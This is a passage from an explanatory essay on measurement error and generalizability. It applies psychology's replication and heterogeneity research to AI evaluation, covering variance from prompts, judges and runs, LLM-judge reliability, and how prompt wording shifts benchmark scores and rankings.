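A correct prediction is still not conclusive. Hogarth retells the physician Lewis Thomas's story of an early twentieth-century New York doctor who was famous for diagnosing typhoid in its earliest stages by feeling patients' tongues. His diagnoses proved right a week or so later because he was spreading typhoid with his fingers as he went from bed to bed. If he had instead been detecting the disease, patients whose tongues looked suspicious but whom he never touched would have fallen ill too.

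For this reason Hogarth wanted the supporters of rival theories to agree before an experiment on what evidence to collect and how to interpret each possible result. Researchers often had no rival theory to test. J. Scott Armstrong surveyed the empirical papers that the journal *Management Science* published from 1955 to 1976 and found that only 22% considered more than one hypothesis.

Recent work on personality has had mixed success with advance prediction. In *Cultural Differences in the Personality Triad*, Kuper, Gardiner and colleagues registered their hypotheses before analysing reports from 15,221 people, mostly students, in 61 countries and one other region. Each person described a situation from the previous day and how they had behaved in it. Features of the situation were related to behaviour as expected, and these relations were similar in most countries. These results would be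 expected if stable processes were at work, but the reports could also reflect shared ideas about how people ought to behave in a given situation.

The researchers also tested 15 characteristics of countries that might strengthen or weaken these relations. Psychologists could use theory to predict how a type of situation would affect people in general, but not in which cultures the effect would be strongest. For example, situations had weaker effects in collectivistic cultures, contrary to expectation.

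Individual differences were also hard to predict. Kuper, von Garrel and colleagues (2023), in *Distinguishing four types of Person × Situation interactions*, showed standard pictures and videos of situations to 1,440 people in two online studies. People differed a great deal in which situations affected them most, as Mischel and Shoda would expect. But the interactions between standard personality traits and measured features of the situations were very small. A psychologist who had only Ana's personality test results would therefore have little idea which situations irritate her more than they irritate Ben.

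## The case that much of the variation is measurement error

Some changes in a score can be explained by the evaluator's choices alone. The evaluator may have asked too few questions, picked an odd prompt or used an unusually strict judge, and another evaluator's choices would have produced a different score. Cronbach, who came to doubt that general claims last, also helped create a method for estimating such errors. He and two colleagues introduced it in 1963 as generalizability theory. Earlier test theory divided a score into a true value and a single error term, while generalizability theory estimates how much error comes from each source, so that a researcher can see which source to reduce.

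### Splitting up the variance

Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, works through the method on simulated data. In the simulation, 120 learners of English each write to a professor to ask for an extension, and three language models rate how appropriate each request is on a scale from 0 to 5. Each model scores every request five times under each of four wordings of the same marking instructions, which makes 7,200 scores.

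The researcher first chooses the object of measurement, meaning the things the scores are meant to distinguish, which here are the requests. The facets are the other things that vary, such as prompts, judges and repeated runs. For each facet, the researcher must decide which alternatives would have been equally acceptable. Kishore counts a reworded instruction as an acceptable alternative prompt, but an instruction with an extra marking criterion as a different test.

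A facet is random if the values in the study represent a larger set, and fixed if they are the only values of interest. Judges are a random facet if the three in the study represent any competent language model, but a fixed one if the researcher will always use these three and makes no claim about others.

A generalizability study then estimates how much variance comes from each source (the variance components). The components that affect how the requests rank against one another were as follows:

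| Source | Variance |
|---|---|
| Real differences between requests | 1.089 |
| Prompts rank the requests differently (request × prompt) | 0.052 |
| Judges rank the requests differently (request × judge) | 0.154 |
| Request × prompt × judge | 0.072 |
| Repeated runs and anything unexplained | 0.108 |

The last step is the design study, which projects the error of an evaluation that nobody has run yet. It divides each error component by the number of conditions that the new evaluation would average over. With one prompt, one judge and one run, nothing averages out, and the error variance is 0.052 + 0.154 + 0.072 + 0.108 = 0.386. The generalizability coefficient is the share of variance that comes from the object of measurement:

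1.089 / (1.089 + 0.386) = 0.74

Running the same judge and prompt five times divides only the 0.108 by five and raises the coefficient to 0.78. Scoring each request four times, using two judges with two prompts each, raises it to 0.88. A researcher who compared only repeated runs would have missed the error that comes from the choice of judge and prompt, because repeated runs of each combination agreed closely (a reliability of about 0.93).

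Some differences between judges don't affect the ranking, such as when one judge gives every request an extra half point. That half point is an error only when the absolute score matters, as it would with a pass mark.

Treating a facet as fixed rather than random also changes the coefficient. With four prompts, three judges and one run, it is 0.93 if judges are random and 0.98 if they are fixed. The higher figure is valid only for claims about how these three judges would score the requests.

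### One prompt and a thousand questions

Suppose an evaluator wants to know a model's accuracy on a broad class of questions, and the model gets about 72% of them right. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the variance of a single answer is about 0.2. In this invented example, 0.16 of that comes from items, because some questions are harder than others. Prompts contribute only 0.0009, so accuracy has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points across prompts.

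The remaining 0.04 combines the interaction between item and prompt (a question may be confusing in only one wording) with luck on individual attempts. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter, explains that an evaluator can separate an interaction from luck only by collecting repeated answers under the same conditions.

With *N* items and *V* prompts, the error variance of the average score is

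0.16/*N* + 0.0009/*V* + 0.04/(*NV*)

and the standard error is its square root.

| Design | Answers needed | Error variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 items, 1 prompt | 1,000 | 0.00016 + 0.0009 + 0.00004 | 0.033 |
| 10,000 items, 1 prompt | 10,000 | 0.000016 + 0.0009 + 0.000004 | 0.030 |
| 1,000 items, 10 prompts | 10,000 | 0.00016 + 0.00009 + 0.000004 | 0.016 |

An evaluator who ignored variation between prompts would calculate an error of √(0.2/1,000), or 0.014, for the first design. The true error is more than twice as large. Prompts account for less than half a percent of the variance in a single answer but 82% of the error variance in the average, because adding items shrinks every other source of error. Using ten times as many items barely reduces the true error, while using ten prompts on the original items halves it. The larger test is also more misleading, since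 the evaluator's calculated error falls to 0.0045 while the true error is still 0.030.

A standard error of 0.014 would be correct for a narrower claim, about how the model does on such questions with this exact prompt. If the claim covers only these 1,000 questions with this prompt, the standard error is at most √(0.04/1,000), or 0.006. A single run can therefore have a standard error of 0.6, 1.4 or 3.3 percentage points, depending on which claim the evaluator makes.

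NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which treats the test items as fixed, from generalized accuracy, which treats them as a random sample. It estimates both with a statistical model that separates variation between items from variation between repeated attempts at the same item. An evaluator who reports the small error for benchmark accuracy beside a claim about generalized accuracy will sound more certain than the data allow.

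The error from using a single prompt matters less when the evaluator compares two models. If the prompt lowers both scores by 3 points, the difference between them stays the same. The prompt distorts the comparison only to the extent that it affects the models differently, and estimating that extent requires several prompts and several models.

### Stimuli as samples

Tal Yarkoni's *The generalizability crisis* describes many psychologists making a mistake like that of an evaluator who forgets that prompts are a sample. They routinely model the people in a study as a random sample, but few do the same for stimuli, tasks or research sites, although they clearly intend their conclusions to cover others. Yarkoni shows that this can greatly increase the rate of false positives.

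Suppose 500 people read a sad story, 500 others read a cheerful one, and the first group then gives less to charity. With 1,000 readers, the chance difference between the groups is small. But suppose stories also shift donations for reasons besides mood, with a standard deviation of 50 cents per story. The difference between any two stories then has a standard deviation of 71 cents, however many people read them. The experiment could be convincing evidence that these two stories have different effects but weak evidence that sadness makes people less generous.

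Yarkoni thinks many of psychology's problems, including the failure of many published findings to replicate, arise because psychologists make claims that go beyond what their statistics cover.

A published reply, *Observing effects in various contexts won't give us general psychological theories* (2021), disputes the remedy, arguing that generalization comes from a theory of what different cases have in common and that observing an effect in many settings can't replace such a theory. It adds that past observations are an especially poor guide in psychology because people behave differently once they know more. Gergen had made much the same point. The reply proposes that psychologists study how people form new representations of their surroundings and apply them.

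The reply is right that a sample of stories, however large, is no guide to kinds of stories the researcher never sampled. Deciding which stories belong to the same kind also takes some theory. But testing a theory about sadness still requires distinguishing sadness from the peculiarities of two stories, and the obvious way to do that is to use many stories. An evaluator of AI systems therefore needs both sampling and theory.

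### How much of the variance comes from judges and prompts

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, estimated variance components for real AI evaluations. The statistical model treats each score as a sum:

score = overall mean + item + prompt + temperature + model + two-way interactions + unexplained variation + variation between repeated runs

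Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's output is. "Model" here means the judge, or the model under test if there is no judge. Messing includes five interactions: items with prompts, items with temperatures, items with models, prompts with temperatures, and prompts with models. Items and prompts are random facets, while temperatures and models are fixed because evaluators usually choose them deliberately. When the system is an agent, different scaffolds count as different prompts.

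One application used AILuminate, a benchmark that tests whether models give unsafe responses. Messing collected 141 responses from four models and had three judges mark each as safe or unsafe under several wordings of the judging instructions. About 94% of the responses were safe, and the judges disagreed mostly about borderline cases. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and disagreement about particular items accounted for another 16.7%.

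The wording of the instructions alone accounted for less than 0.5% of the variation, but its interaction with the judges accounted for 12.4%. Similarly, changing the format made little difference on average for the invented models A and B because it helped one and hurt the other.

The three judges read identical responses, so their disagreement has nothing to do with how the four models behaved. Most of the variance in this benchmark's average score was therefore measurement error. That error was systematic rather than random. Variation between repeated runs was large for single items, but it mostly averaged out and contributed less than 0.5% of the variance in the average. A strict judge would be strict again if the test were repeated, so an evaluator who reused the same judge would get a similar score and might wrongly conclude that it was accurate.

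The exact percentages are less certain. The judges' total share was 73%, and dropping any one judge changed it to between 68% and 83%. That is reassuring, but three judges are too few to estimate how much judges in general differ. In Kishore's simulation, which also had three judges, the estimated variance in judges' strictness was 0.077, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.020 to 4.136. The shares also depend on the study design, since adding items would reduce the items' share and increase the judges' share.

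Messing's design study suggests that using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each would cut this benchmark's standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Using five prompts, three judges and eight repeated runs would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

Results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, were very different. A program marks the answers against a key, so there is no judge. Items accounted for about 80% of the variance, while all the terms involving prompts together accounted for 2.7%. Average accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompts.

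Messing had also tried a fifth prompt, which didn't tell the model to answer with a letter. Many of its responses were cut off, and counting those as wrong would have raised the prompts' share from 2.7% to 70%. Messing excluded this prompt because it changed the answer format, which is reasonable, but the finding that prompts hardly matter on MMLU therefore applies only to prompts that specify the format. (Experiments designed to look for prompt sensitivity have found much larger effects.)

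The fifth prompt also supports the reply to Yarkoni. An evaluator who knows that responses were cut off can predict which other prompts will have the same problem, and can fix it by asking for a letter or allowing longer answers. Averaging the fifth prompt with the other four would only have produced a lower score and a wider margin of error.

### Intervals that get worse with more data

A 95% confidence interval should contain the quantity it estimates in 95% of repeated samples. Messing tested this on 4,676 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Three judges scored each comparison under five prompts, and Messing treated the average over all 15 combinations as the correct value. Intervals based on one judge and one prompt did reasonably well with 100 comparisons. With 2,000 comparisons, only 78% of the intervals contained the correct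 value, because the extra data had narrowed them around a single judge's scores. Intervals that allowed for differences between judges and prompts contained the correct value at least 95% of the time.

The "correct value" in that test was the opinion of a panel of language models, which could be wrong. But averaging also brought the judges closer to the human voters. When judges rated the comparisons on a five-point scale, a single judge agreed with the voter 67.0% of the time and the average agreed 72.5%. When judges only picked a winner, the improvement was smaller, from 68.3% to 69.6%.

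### Telling systems apart

People who read a leaderboard mainly want to know which system is better. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, therefore makes the system the object of measurement, whereas Messing's analysis is mainly about the scoring of items. Anand collected about 350,000 judgments of 42 systems (14 models with three prompt configurations each) from nine judges, using questions from three public benchmarks and one new set. The error variance for comparing systems is

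σ²(system × item)/*n*ᵢ + σ²(system × judge)/*n*ⱼ + σ²(system × item × judge)/(*n*ᵢ*n*ⱼ) + σ²(residual)/(*n*ᵢ*n*ⱼ*n*ᵣ)

for *n*ᵢ items, *n*ⱼ judges and *n*ᵣ repeated runs. As the number of items grows, every term disappears except the system × judge term. If a judge likes one system's chatty style, it will probably like that style on every question, and more questions won't correct the preference. With a single judge, the generalizability coefficient can therefore never exceed

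σ²(system) / (σ²(system) + σ²(system × judge))

On questions from MT-Bench, a benchmark of open-ended conversations, this ceiling was 0.60, below the minimum of 0.8 that researchers often require. A ceiling of 0.60 means the judges' preferences for particular systems produced two-thirds as much variance as the real differences between systems.

The ceiling depends heavily on which judges are included in the pool. Anand's nine judges included a deliberately weak model, an outdated one and a second copy of another judge. Without those three, the ceiling rose to 0.798 on MT-Bench and was between 0.83 and 0.93 on the other three sets of questions. Choosing the judge carefully can therefore remove much of the problem, although on MT-Bench a single judge would still fall just short of 0.8, however many questions were used.

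Anand also compared these errors with the improvements that researchers report. With one judge and MT-Bench's usual 80 questions, two systems must differ by about 0.54 points on a five-point range before the difference is reliable. All 17 published MT-Bench improvements that Anand found were smaller than this, with a median of 0.17 points after conversion to the same range. The threshold came from Anand's own general scoring instructions, but MT-Bench's official instructions lowered it only slightly, from 0.61 to 0.56, in a matched comparison with 30 questions. Some of the 17 improvements may still be real, since failing to detect a small difference doesn't show that there is none.

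Changing the judges' task made a much larger difference. When four judges picked the better of two answers instead of scoring each one, they almost agreed about which systems were best, and the ceiling rose to 0.986. This part of the study covered only 11 systems, but even the lower end of the confidence interval was 0.934. Pairwise comparison introduced its own bias, as systems won 8.6 percentage points more often when the judge saw their answer first, but an evaluator can deal with that by showing every pair in both orders. Much of the apparent disagreement between judges about the systems seems to have come from the difficulty of giving a number to a single answer.

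### Interactions that come from the scale

Some interactions come from the units of the score, often percentages, and better sampling won't remove them. The odds of a right answer are its probability divided by the probability of a wrong one, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Suppose a better prompt multiplies every model's odds by 1.5, which adds 0.405 to the log-odds. A model with 50% accuracy goes from odds of 1 to 1.5, or 60% accuracy. A model with 90% accuracy goes from odds of 9 to 13.5, or 93% accuracy. The first model gains 10 percentage points and the second about 3, although the change in log-odds is the same for both.

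An evaluator who compared percentages would find that the prompt raised the weaker model's score by 10 points and the stronger model's by 3, and would report an interaction between model and prompt. In log-odds, the two gains are equal, so there is no interaction. If the evaluator compared the proportion of errors removed, the stronger model would seem to benefit more, because its error rate fell by 31% and the weaker model's by only 20%.

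*Precise Answers to Vague Questions* (Rohrer and Arslan, 2021) gives a similar example with simulated data. A mentoring programme reduces the share of workers who quit from 4.5% to 1.1% among remote workers and from 46.0% to 32.1% among office workers. The programme prevents more resignations per hundred office workers, but its effect in log-odds is larger for remote workers. Rohrer and Arslan say that the right scale depends on the decision. A company that wants to keep as many staff as possible this year should mentor the office workers. If the high rate of quitting in the office is temporary, and the company wants to know which group's job satisfaction mentoring improves most in the long run, log-odds may be the better scale.

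The choice of scale also affects variance components. When Messing analysed the MMLU results in log-odds instead of percentages, the prompts' share of the variance rose from 2.7% to 6.1%. Items still had the largest share, so the main conclusion held, but the two prompt shares are not directly comparable.

No such change of scale can remove a crossover like the one between models A and B, because A would still lead in one format and trail in the other.

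### Which contexts the average represents

An evaluator who averages over ten prompts assumes that they represent the prompts that matter. In the invented example, ten prompts reduced the standard error to 1.6 percentage points. Suppose one researcher wrote all ten in tidy English, while real users make typing errors and leave out information. If the model does 8 points worse on the users' messages, the ten-prompt average will overstate its score for those users by about 8 points. Another hundred tidy prompts would make the estimate more precise without bringing it closer to the users' results. A sample with both kinds of prompt can still mislead if the proportions are wrong, unless the evaluator reweights the results.

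Messing acknowledges that the same limit applies to items. A toxic-language benchmark with no coded hate speech can produce a very precise score that does not measure performance on coded hate speech. Messing's data are all in English and include no ambiguous tasks that call for open-ended reasoning.

Agreement between judges also makes the errors they all share look like real differences. Kishore built such an error into the simulation by making the language models, but not the human raters, favour longer requests. An increase of 9.5 words (one standard deviation of length) raised the models' score for a request by 0.23 points relative to the human scores. The generalizability coefficient was still 0.93, and the models' scores correlated 0.88 with the human average. Kishore could detect the bias only by checking whether the gap between the models' and humans' scores grew with length.

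Whether an interaction counts as error depends on who will use the result. Messing reanalysed Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests how well agents carry out tasks through the command line, using data on 17 models under six scaffolds. The benchmark's published intervals account only for variation between repeated runs of the same 89 tasks, and they don't overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard. Some models did better with one scaffold and some with another, and this interaction had a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points. When Messing also accounted for this interaction and for variation between tasks, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

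That calculation is right for someone who wants to know which model is better across scaffolds in general. For a company that has already chosen its scaffold, the 3.5 points are part of the difference it wants to measure, so it should compare the models in that scaffold.

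## How large context effects proved to be in psychology

The arguments about interactions, stable processes and measurement error lead to different expectations about what happens when an experiment is repeated elsewhere. If interactions limit every general claim, results should vary widely from place to place, whereas if measurement error explains most of the variation, large studies that follow the same procedure should mostly agree. Psychologists had little data on this until the 2010s, when groups of laboratories began repeating published experiments together.

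### Rating how much a finding depends on context

The Reproducibility Project: Psychology, which reported in 2015, repeated 100 studies from cognitive and social-personality psychology, and well under half of the findings replicated. Jay Van Bavel and three colleagues suggested in 2016 that context was part of the reason. Three raters scored how much each original finding was likely to depend on context, such as the time and place of the study. NCSE's *Scientific Study Proves Scientific Studies Can’t Prove Anything* includes one of Van Bavel's examples, a study of whether African Americans find an advertisement for a "color-blind" workplace reassuring or threatening. The answer could easily differ between Alabama in the 1960s and Atlanta in the 2000s, whereas a study of how people see the shapes and colours of abstract objects should give much the same result in both settings.

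Findings with higher context-sensitivity scores were less likely to replicate. The correlation was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variance in replication success. The link remained after the team adjusted for the original studies' sample sizes (Psych Brief, 2016, *The replication crisis, context sensitivity, and the Simpson’s (Paradox)*). However, replication success depended more on how surprising the result was and on the replication's statistical power (its chance of detecting a real effect).

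In *The association between “contextual dependence” and replicability in psychology may be spurious*, Inbar reanalysed the ratings and argued that the link came from a difference between the two fields.

| | Cognitive | Social-personality |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 43 | 57 |
| Share that replicated | 53% | 28% |
| Correlation between context score and replication | −0.04 | −0.08 |

The raters gave social-personality studies much higher scores for context sensitivity than cognitive studies, and the social-personality studies also replicated less often. Pooling the two fields therefore produces a correlation between context sensitivity and failure to replicate, although there is almost none within either field. Van Bavel's team had checked only whether the correlation differed between the fields, and it didn't because it was close to zero in both. Inbar compares this to finding that people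 with beards are taller, then finding no link between beards and height among men or among women, which would confirm that sex explained the original correlation.

The reanalysis removes most of the evidence for a link but doesn't rule one out. With so few studies in each field, the data are still compatible with a true correlation of −0.23 within both. Inbar grants that context might also be why the fields differ. Van Bavel replied that a reanalysis shouldn't control for field, because field is part of what the scores were meant to capture. But the fields also differ in other ways, and these data can't separate those explanations from context. For example, cognitive psychologists more often test each participant under every condition, which makes an experiment more precise.

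### The same experiments in many places

A more direct method is to run one experiment in many places and see how much the results differ. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello, O'Donnell and colleagues, 2018) did this for 28 published findings, with 15,305 participants in 125 samples from 36 countries and territories. It ran each experiment in about half of the samples.

Fifteen of the 28 findings (54%) replicated, by the usual standard of a statistically significant effect in the original direction. The effects were also much smaller, with a median Cohen's *d* of 0.15 in the replications, compared with 0.60 in the original studies. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups.

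Results depended more on which effect the researchers were studying than on where they studied it. The setting (laboratory or online) and the order of the tasks made very little difference. Results also differed little between samples from WEIRD countries (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) and samples from elsewhere. *Kinds of Replication* cites an analysis of 68 effects from projects of this type, which found little or no variation between sites for most effects.

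### Separating real variation from chance

Results would differ between sites by chance even if the true effect were the same everywhere. Let *d*ᵢ be the result at site *i*, SEᵢ its standard error, and *d̄* the average over *k* sites, with more weight on the more precise results. Then

Q = Σ (*d*ᵢ − *d̄*)² / SEᵢ²

If the true effect is the same at every site, Q averages *k* − 1. A much larger Q is evidence of heterogeneity, meaning that the true effect differs between sites. I² = (Q − (*k* − 1)) / Q estimates the share of the observed variation that is due to heterogeneity. Tau estimates the standard deviation of the true effects, in the same units as *d*.

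In Many Labs 2, the Q test for heterogeneity was significant for 11 of the 28 effects. Only one effect had a tau above 0.20, which Klein and colleagues describe as moderate heterogeneity. Eight others had a tau near or slightly above 0.10, which they describe as slight.

Whether a tau of 0.10 is slight depends on the average effect. Suppose the true effects across sites follow a bell curve. If they average 0.60, a tau of 0.10 puts 95% of sites between about 0.40 and 0.80, so the effect is substantial nearly everywhere. If they average 0.15, the range is about −0.05 to 0.35, so the effect is absent at some sites and twice its average size at others.

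The Q test can also fail to detect variation of this size. The samples averaged about 120 people, so a comparison of two equal groups would have a standard error of roughly 0.18. With 60 such sites and a tau of 0.10, Q would average 59 × (1 + 0.10²/0.18²), or about 77. The threshold for significance at the 5% level is 78, so a project like this would miss the variation about half the time.

### Why the variation could look small

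If the findings that failed to replicate were false positives, the true effect was zero at every site and so could not vary between sites. Small effects also have little room to vary. A condition that halves an effect lowers *d* from 0.80 to 0.40 when the effect is large, but only from 0.10 to 0.05 when it is small, and few studies could detect the second change. In Many Labs 2, most of the effects with significant heterogeneity were among the largest.

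An average near zero could also hide large effects in opposite directions, as the averages did for the invented models A and B. Q would then be high, because many sites would be far from the average. Klein and colleagues found significant heterogeneity in only one effect that averaged near zero, so large reversals can't explain most of the failures.

The samples may also have been too similar. Schimmelpfennig, Spicer and colleagues, in *A Problem in Theory and More*, point out that 39% of the participants were in the United States. On a measure of cultural distance based on an international survey of values, the average sample was 0.055 from the United States, closer than Germany (0.069), while the most distant countries are about 0.3 away. They simulated projects with the same mix of countries and an effect of 0.35 in the United States that disappeared in the most distant countries. The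 comparison of WEIRD countries with others detected this pattern in only about 30% of the simulations, and the Q test in 6%.

Many Labs 2 is therefore weak evidence that culture makes no difference to these effects. It is better evidence that culture doesn't explain the failed replications, because the samples were culturally so close to the United States. If an American finding shrank steadily with cultural distance and vanished at 0.15, it would keep 63% of its original size at a distance of 0.055, but the median effect in the replications was only a quarter of the original median.

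### Different experiments on the same question

The laboratories in Many Labs 2 all used the same materials, so the project could not show how much results depend on the materials. In *Crowdsourcing Hypothesis Tests*, Landy and colleagues (2020) asked 15 research teams to design their own experiments on the same five questions, about subjects such as moral judgment and negotiation. They randomly assigned more than 15,000 participants to one version of each experiment. Although random assignment made the groups similar, effect sizes differed greatly between versions.

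*Heterogeneity in effect size estimates* (Holzmeister et al., 2024) compared three sources of variation using 86 earlier projects. Effects tended to differ little between populations but much more between study designs and between ways of analysing the data. The estimates are uncertain because only 11 of the projects varied the design and only five varied the analysis.

Krefeld-Schwalb and Hua, in *Measuring population heterogeneity requires heterogeneous populations*, object that how much variation researchers find between populations depends on which populations they sample. In *Exposing omitted moderators*, Krefeld-Schwalb and other colleagues had found substantial variation among more than 11,000 people from one in-person and ten online panels. Participants' attentiveness, experience and intelligence helped explain why the samples gave different results. It makes sense that attentiveness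 matters when the intervention is a text, since a text can have little effect on someone who barely reads it.

These results support Yarkoni's warning about treating one set of stimuli as representative of all the others. If two laboratories get the same score on an AI benchmark using the same prompts, their agreement is like the agreement between sites in Many Labs 2. A different benchmark for the same ability could still produce a very different result.

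### Planning studies to find the differences

*Behavioural science is unlikely to change the world without a heterogeneity revolution* (Bryan, Tipton and Yeager, 2021) argues that most interventions work better for some people and places than for others, and that researchers should plan their samples to measure this. Few researchers do. In a review of 154 studies of nudges (interventions that steer people's choices without mandates or large incentives), 98% of the studies used samples chosen for convenience, and only 18% reported even minimal information about characteristics that might change the effect.

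One cautionary example is the company Opower, which told households how their energy use compared with their neighbours'. In 17 field experiments with about 600,000 households, this reduced energy use by an average of 2%. When the programme reached another 8 million households, the average effect was markedly smaller. With samples this large, chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The communities that joined first had been richer and more concerned about the environment, and richer households can have easy ways to save energy, such as heating a swimming pool less. H. Allcott, who carried out both evaluations, identified these likely moderators afterwards from the data that happened to be available.

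The National Study of Learning Mindsets chose its moderators in advance. It gave students in a random sample of US public high schools a short online lesson teaching that intelligence can develop, and measured whether the norms among students at each school supported this idea. The lesson raised the grades of lower-achieving students overall. In a preregistered analysis, it worked in schools with supportive norms but not in schools with unsupportive ones, and the difference was clearest in schools with low or medium achievement.

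This study passed the kind of advance test that a claim about stable processes requires. It is less clear that the norms caused the difference, because nobody randomly assigned them to schools. Schools with supportive norms might also have had better teachers, for instance. Bryan and colleagues suggest combining the lesson with an attempt to change a school's norms through its most influential students.

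They also suggest that heterogeneity may explain most of the inconsistency between original studies and replications. Many Labs 2 is hard to reconcile with this, at least for the experiments it covered. Bryan, Yeager and O'Brien (2019), in *Replicator degrees of freedom allow publication of misleading failures to replicate*, reply that such projects compared arbitrarily chosen conditions, such as taking part in person or online. That is a fair criticism of the tests of particular moderators, but Q and tau don't depend on the choice of moderator. Any influential condition that differs between sites will tend to increase them. Only a condition that was the same at nearly every site, such as the decade, would leave them unchanged.

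### Why published interactions seldom replicate

*In Search of the Lost Interaction* (Schweizer and Köppel, 2025) discusses an analysis by Altmejd and colleagues of 131 attempts to replicate published effects. Of the 41 interactions, 8 replicated (20%), compared with 48 of the 90 other effects (53%).

One likely reason is that the original studies were too small. Suppose a teaching method raises marks under one teacher and has no effect under another. Detecting this interaction takes four times as many pupils as detecting the effect under the first teacher. Similarly, comparing the difference between models A and B across two languages took four times as many answers for the same precision. If the effect is only weaker under the second teacher, the study must be larger still. If the effect reverses, the interaction is easier to detect, because the gap between the two effects is larger than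 either effect alone.

According to estimates cited by Schweizer and Köppel, a study needs 256 participants for an 80% chance of detecting a typical interaction in which the effect reverses, 1,024 if the effect disappears and 5,575 if it only weakens. Most psychological studies have too few participants.

Small studies also make positive results less trustworthy. Suppose psychologists test 1,000 interactions, of which 200 are real, and use a 5% significance threshold. About 40 of the 800 false ones will appear significant by chance. If the studies are large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting each real interaction, they will also detect about 160 real ones, so 80% of the significant results will be true. If the studies are so small that the chance is only 20%, they will detect about 40 real ones, and half of the significant results will be false. The share of false results rises further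 if the psychologists test interactions they have no good reason to expect, for instance by looking for an effect separately in men and women after failing to find it overall.

The low replication rate therefore suggests that many published interactions are false, but it doesn't show that interactions are rare. It also makes it more likely that small samples produced the conflicting results that discouraged Cronbach.

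### Which arguments the data support

Measurement error is the best explanation for the failed replications and the unreliable interactions. It doesn't explain why Opower's effect shrank when the programme reached different communities, because the samples there were huge.

Cronbach's view fits the Opower results well but not the small differences between sites in Many Labs 2. Changing the materials had a larger effect than changing the laboratory, so a general claim needs more support when it extends to new materials than to new laboratories. The mindset study shows that researchers can sometimes predict where an effect will appear, but one success is limited evidence that stable processes make such prediction possible in general.

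### When someone proposes the moderator afterwards

Moeller, Dietrich and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizability Crisis Meets Heterogeneity Revolution*, distinguish two kinds of failure. A finding fails to replicate if new data collected under similar conditions give a different result. It fails to generalize if it holds under the original conditions but not others. They argue that nobody can tell these apart with certainty, because of the hidden moderator problem. No two studies have identical conditions, since at least the date and the participants differ, so after any failure, the original result may have been false or an unnoticed difference may have removed a real effect.

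In 1988 Fritz Strack and colleagues reported that people found cartoons funnier while holding a pen in their mouths in a way that used the smiling muscles. Seventeen laboratories later failed to reproduce this. They had monitored participants with cameras, unlike the original study, and the cartoons from the 1980s had become less funny. Either difference could explain the failure, but the original result could also have been false. Testing the camera explanation required new experiments, some of which suggested that being watched weakens the effect.

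Replication Index, a blog about replicability, argues against attributing many failed replications to differences in context. If effects were so sensitive to context, the original researchers should often have failed to find them too, yet over 90% of the findings in psychology journals are positive. Bryan, Tipton and Yeager's partial answer is that researchers tend to test a new idea first where they expect it to work. But this could explain most of the positive results only if researchers were very good at choosing favourable conditions that they could not yet describe. Selective publication of positive results is a simpler explanation.

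Repeating an experiment in both the original setting and new ones helps distinguish a false positive from an effect that depends on context. Schweinsberg and colleagues (2015) had 25 research groups repeat ten studies of moral judgment before publication. Two findings received no support. Another replicated consistently in the culture where the researchers had first observed it but not elsewhere, so it was probably not a false positive.

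## Whether prompt wording changes scores and rankings

Someone evaluating an AI model can ask it the same questions again and change only the wording of the prompt, whereas psychologists who repeat an experiment in a new place need new participants, who differ from the old ones in ways nobody recorded. Researchers have varied prompts this way many times since 2023, but they still disagree about how much of the resulting variation comes from the models and how much from the scoring.

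### Early findings

*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) describes two early, often-cited studies. Melanie Sclar and colleagues (2023) changed meaningless details of a prompt's layout, such as capitalization, spacing and separators, and found that accuracy differed by up to 76 percentage points between equivalent formats. Moran Mizrahi and colleagues instead paraphrased the instructions, across 20 models, 39 tasks and more than 6.5 million test instances. They found that different paraphrases changed both the models' scores and their ranking.

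A figure such as "up to 76 points" describes the most extreme case in a study, and one very bad format can produce it. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, tried 30 symbols as separators between the worked examples at the start of a prompt. On MMLU, the choice of symbol changed the scores of three small open models (those whose weights anyone can download) by 18 to 29 points, and could put any of the open models they compared in first place. It changed GPT-4o's score by 46 points, but much of that range came from one symbol. GPT-4o averaged 69% across the symbols, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, and scored lowest with a question mark, at 33%, four standard deviations below the average. Without the question mark, the standard deviation would have been about 6 points, which is still a lot for a change of one character.

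Rankings also depend on who chooses the prompts. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, studied six small embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that a program can compare the texts' meanings. They could move any of the six into first place by giving it its best prompt and the other five their worst. On a real leaderboard, developers can choose only their own model's prompt. When one model had its best prompt and the others kept their defaults, the changes were smaller, such as a rise from fifth place to third.

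### Right answers that the scoring missed

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) suspected in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of this sensitivity to prompt wording came from rigid scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates that GPT-4o wrote by paraphrasing the original prompts. The templates differed in their instructions, their option labels and how they asked for an answer.

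For multiple-choice questions, the conventional method they examined takes the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer, instead of having the model write one. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, switching from lettered to numbered options completely reversed the ranking of four open models. The accuracy of one of them, Gemma 2, ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates.

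Hua and colleagues then had a judge compare each model's written answer with the correct one. Gemma 2 now averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. They also report a range of 17 points under the judge, but 12 scores with that standard deviation can't differ by more than about 2.5 points. A second judge gave almost the same results.

They measured the stability of rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two templates put the models in the same order. These are the averages over all pairs of templates for the same four open models:

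| Benchmark | Conventional scoring | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

A judge isn't always necessary. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the conventional program already recognised equivalent mathematical expressions, and the correlation was 0.96 with either method.

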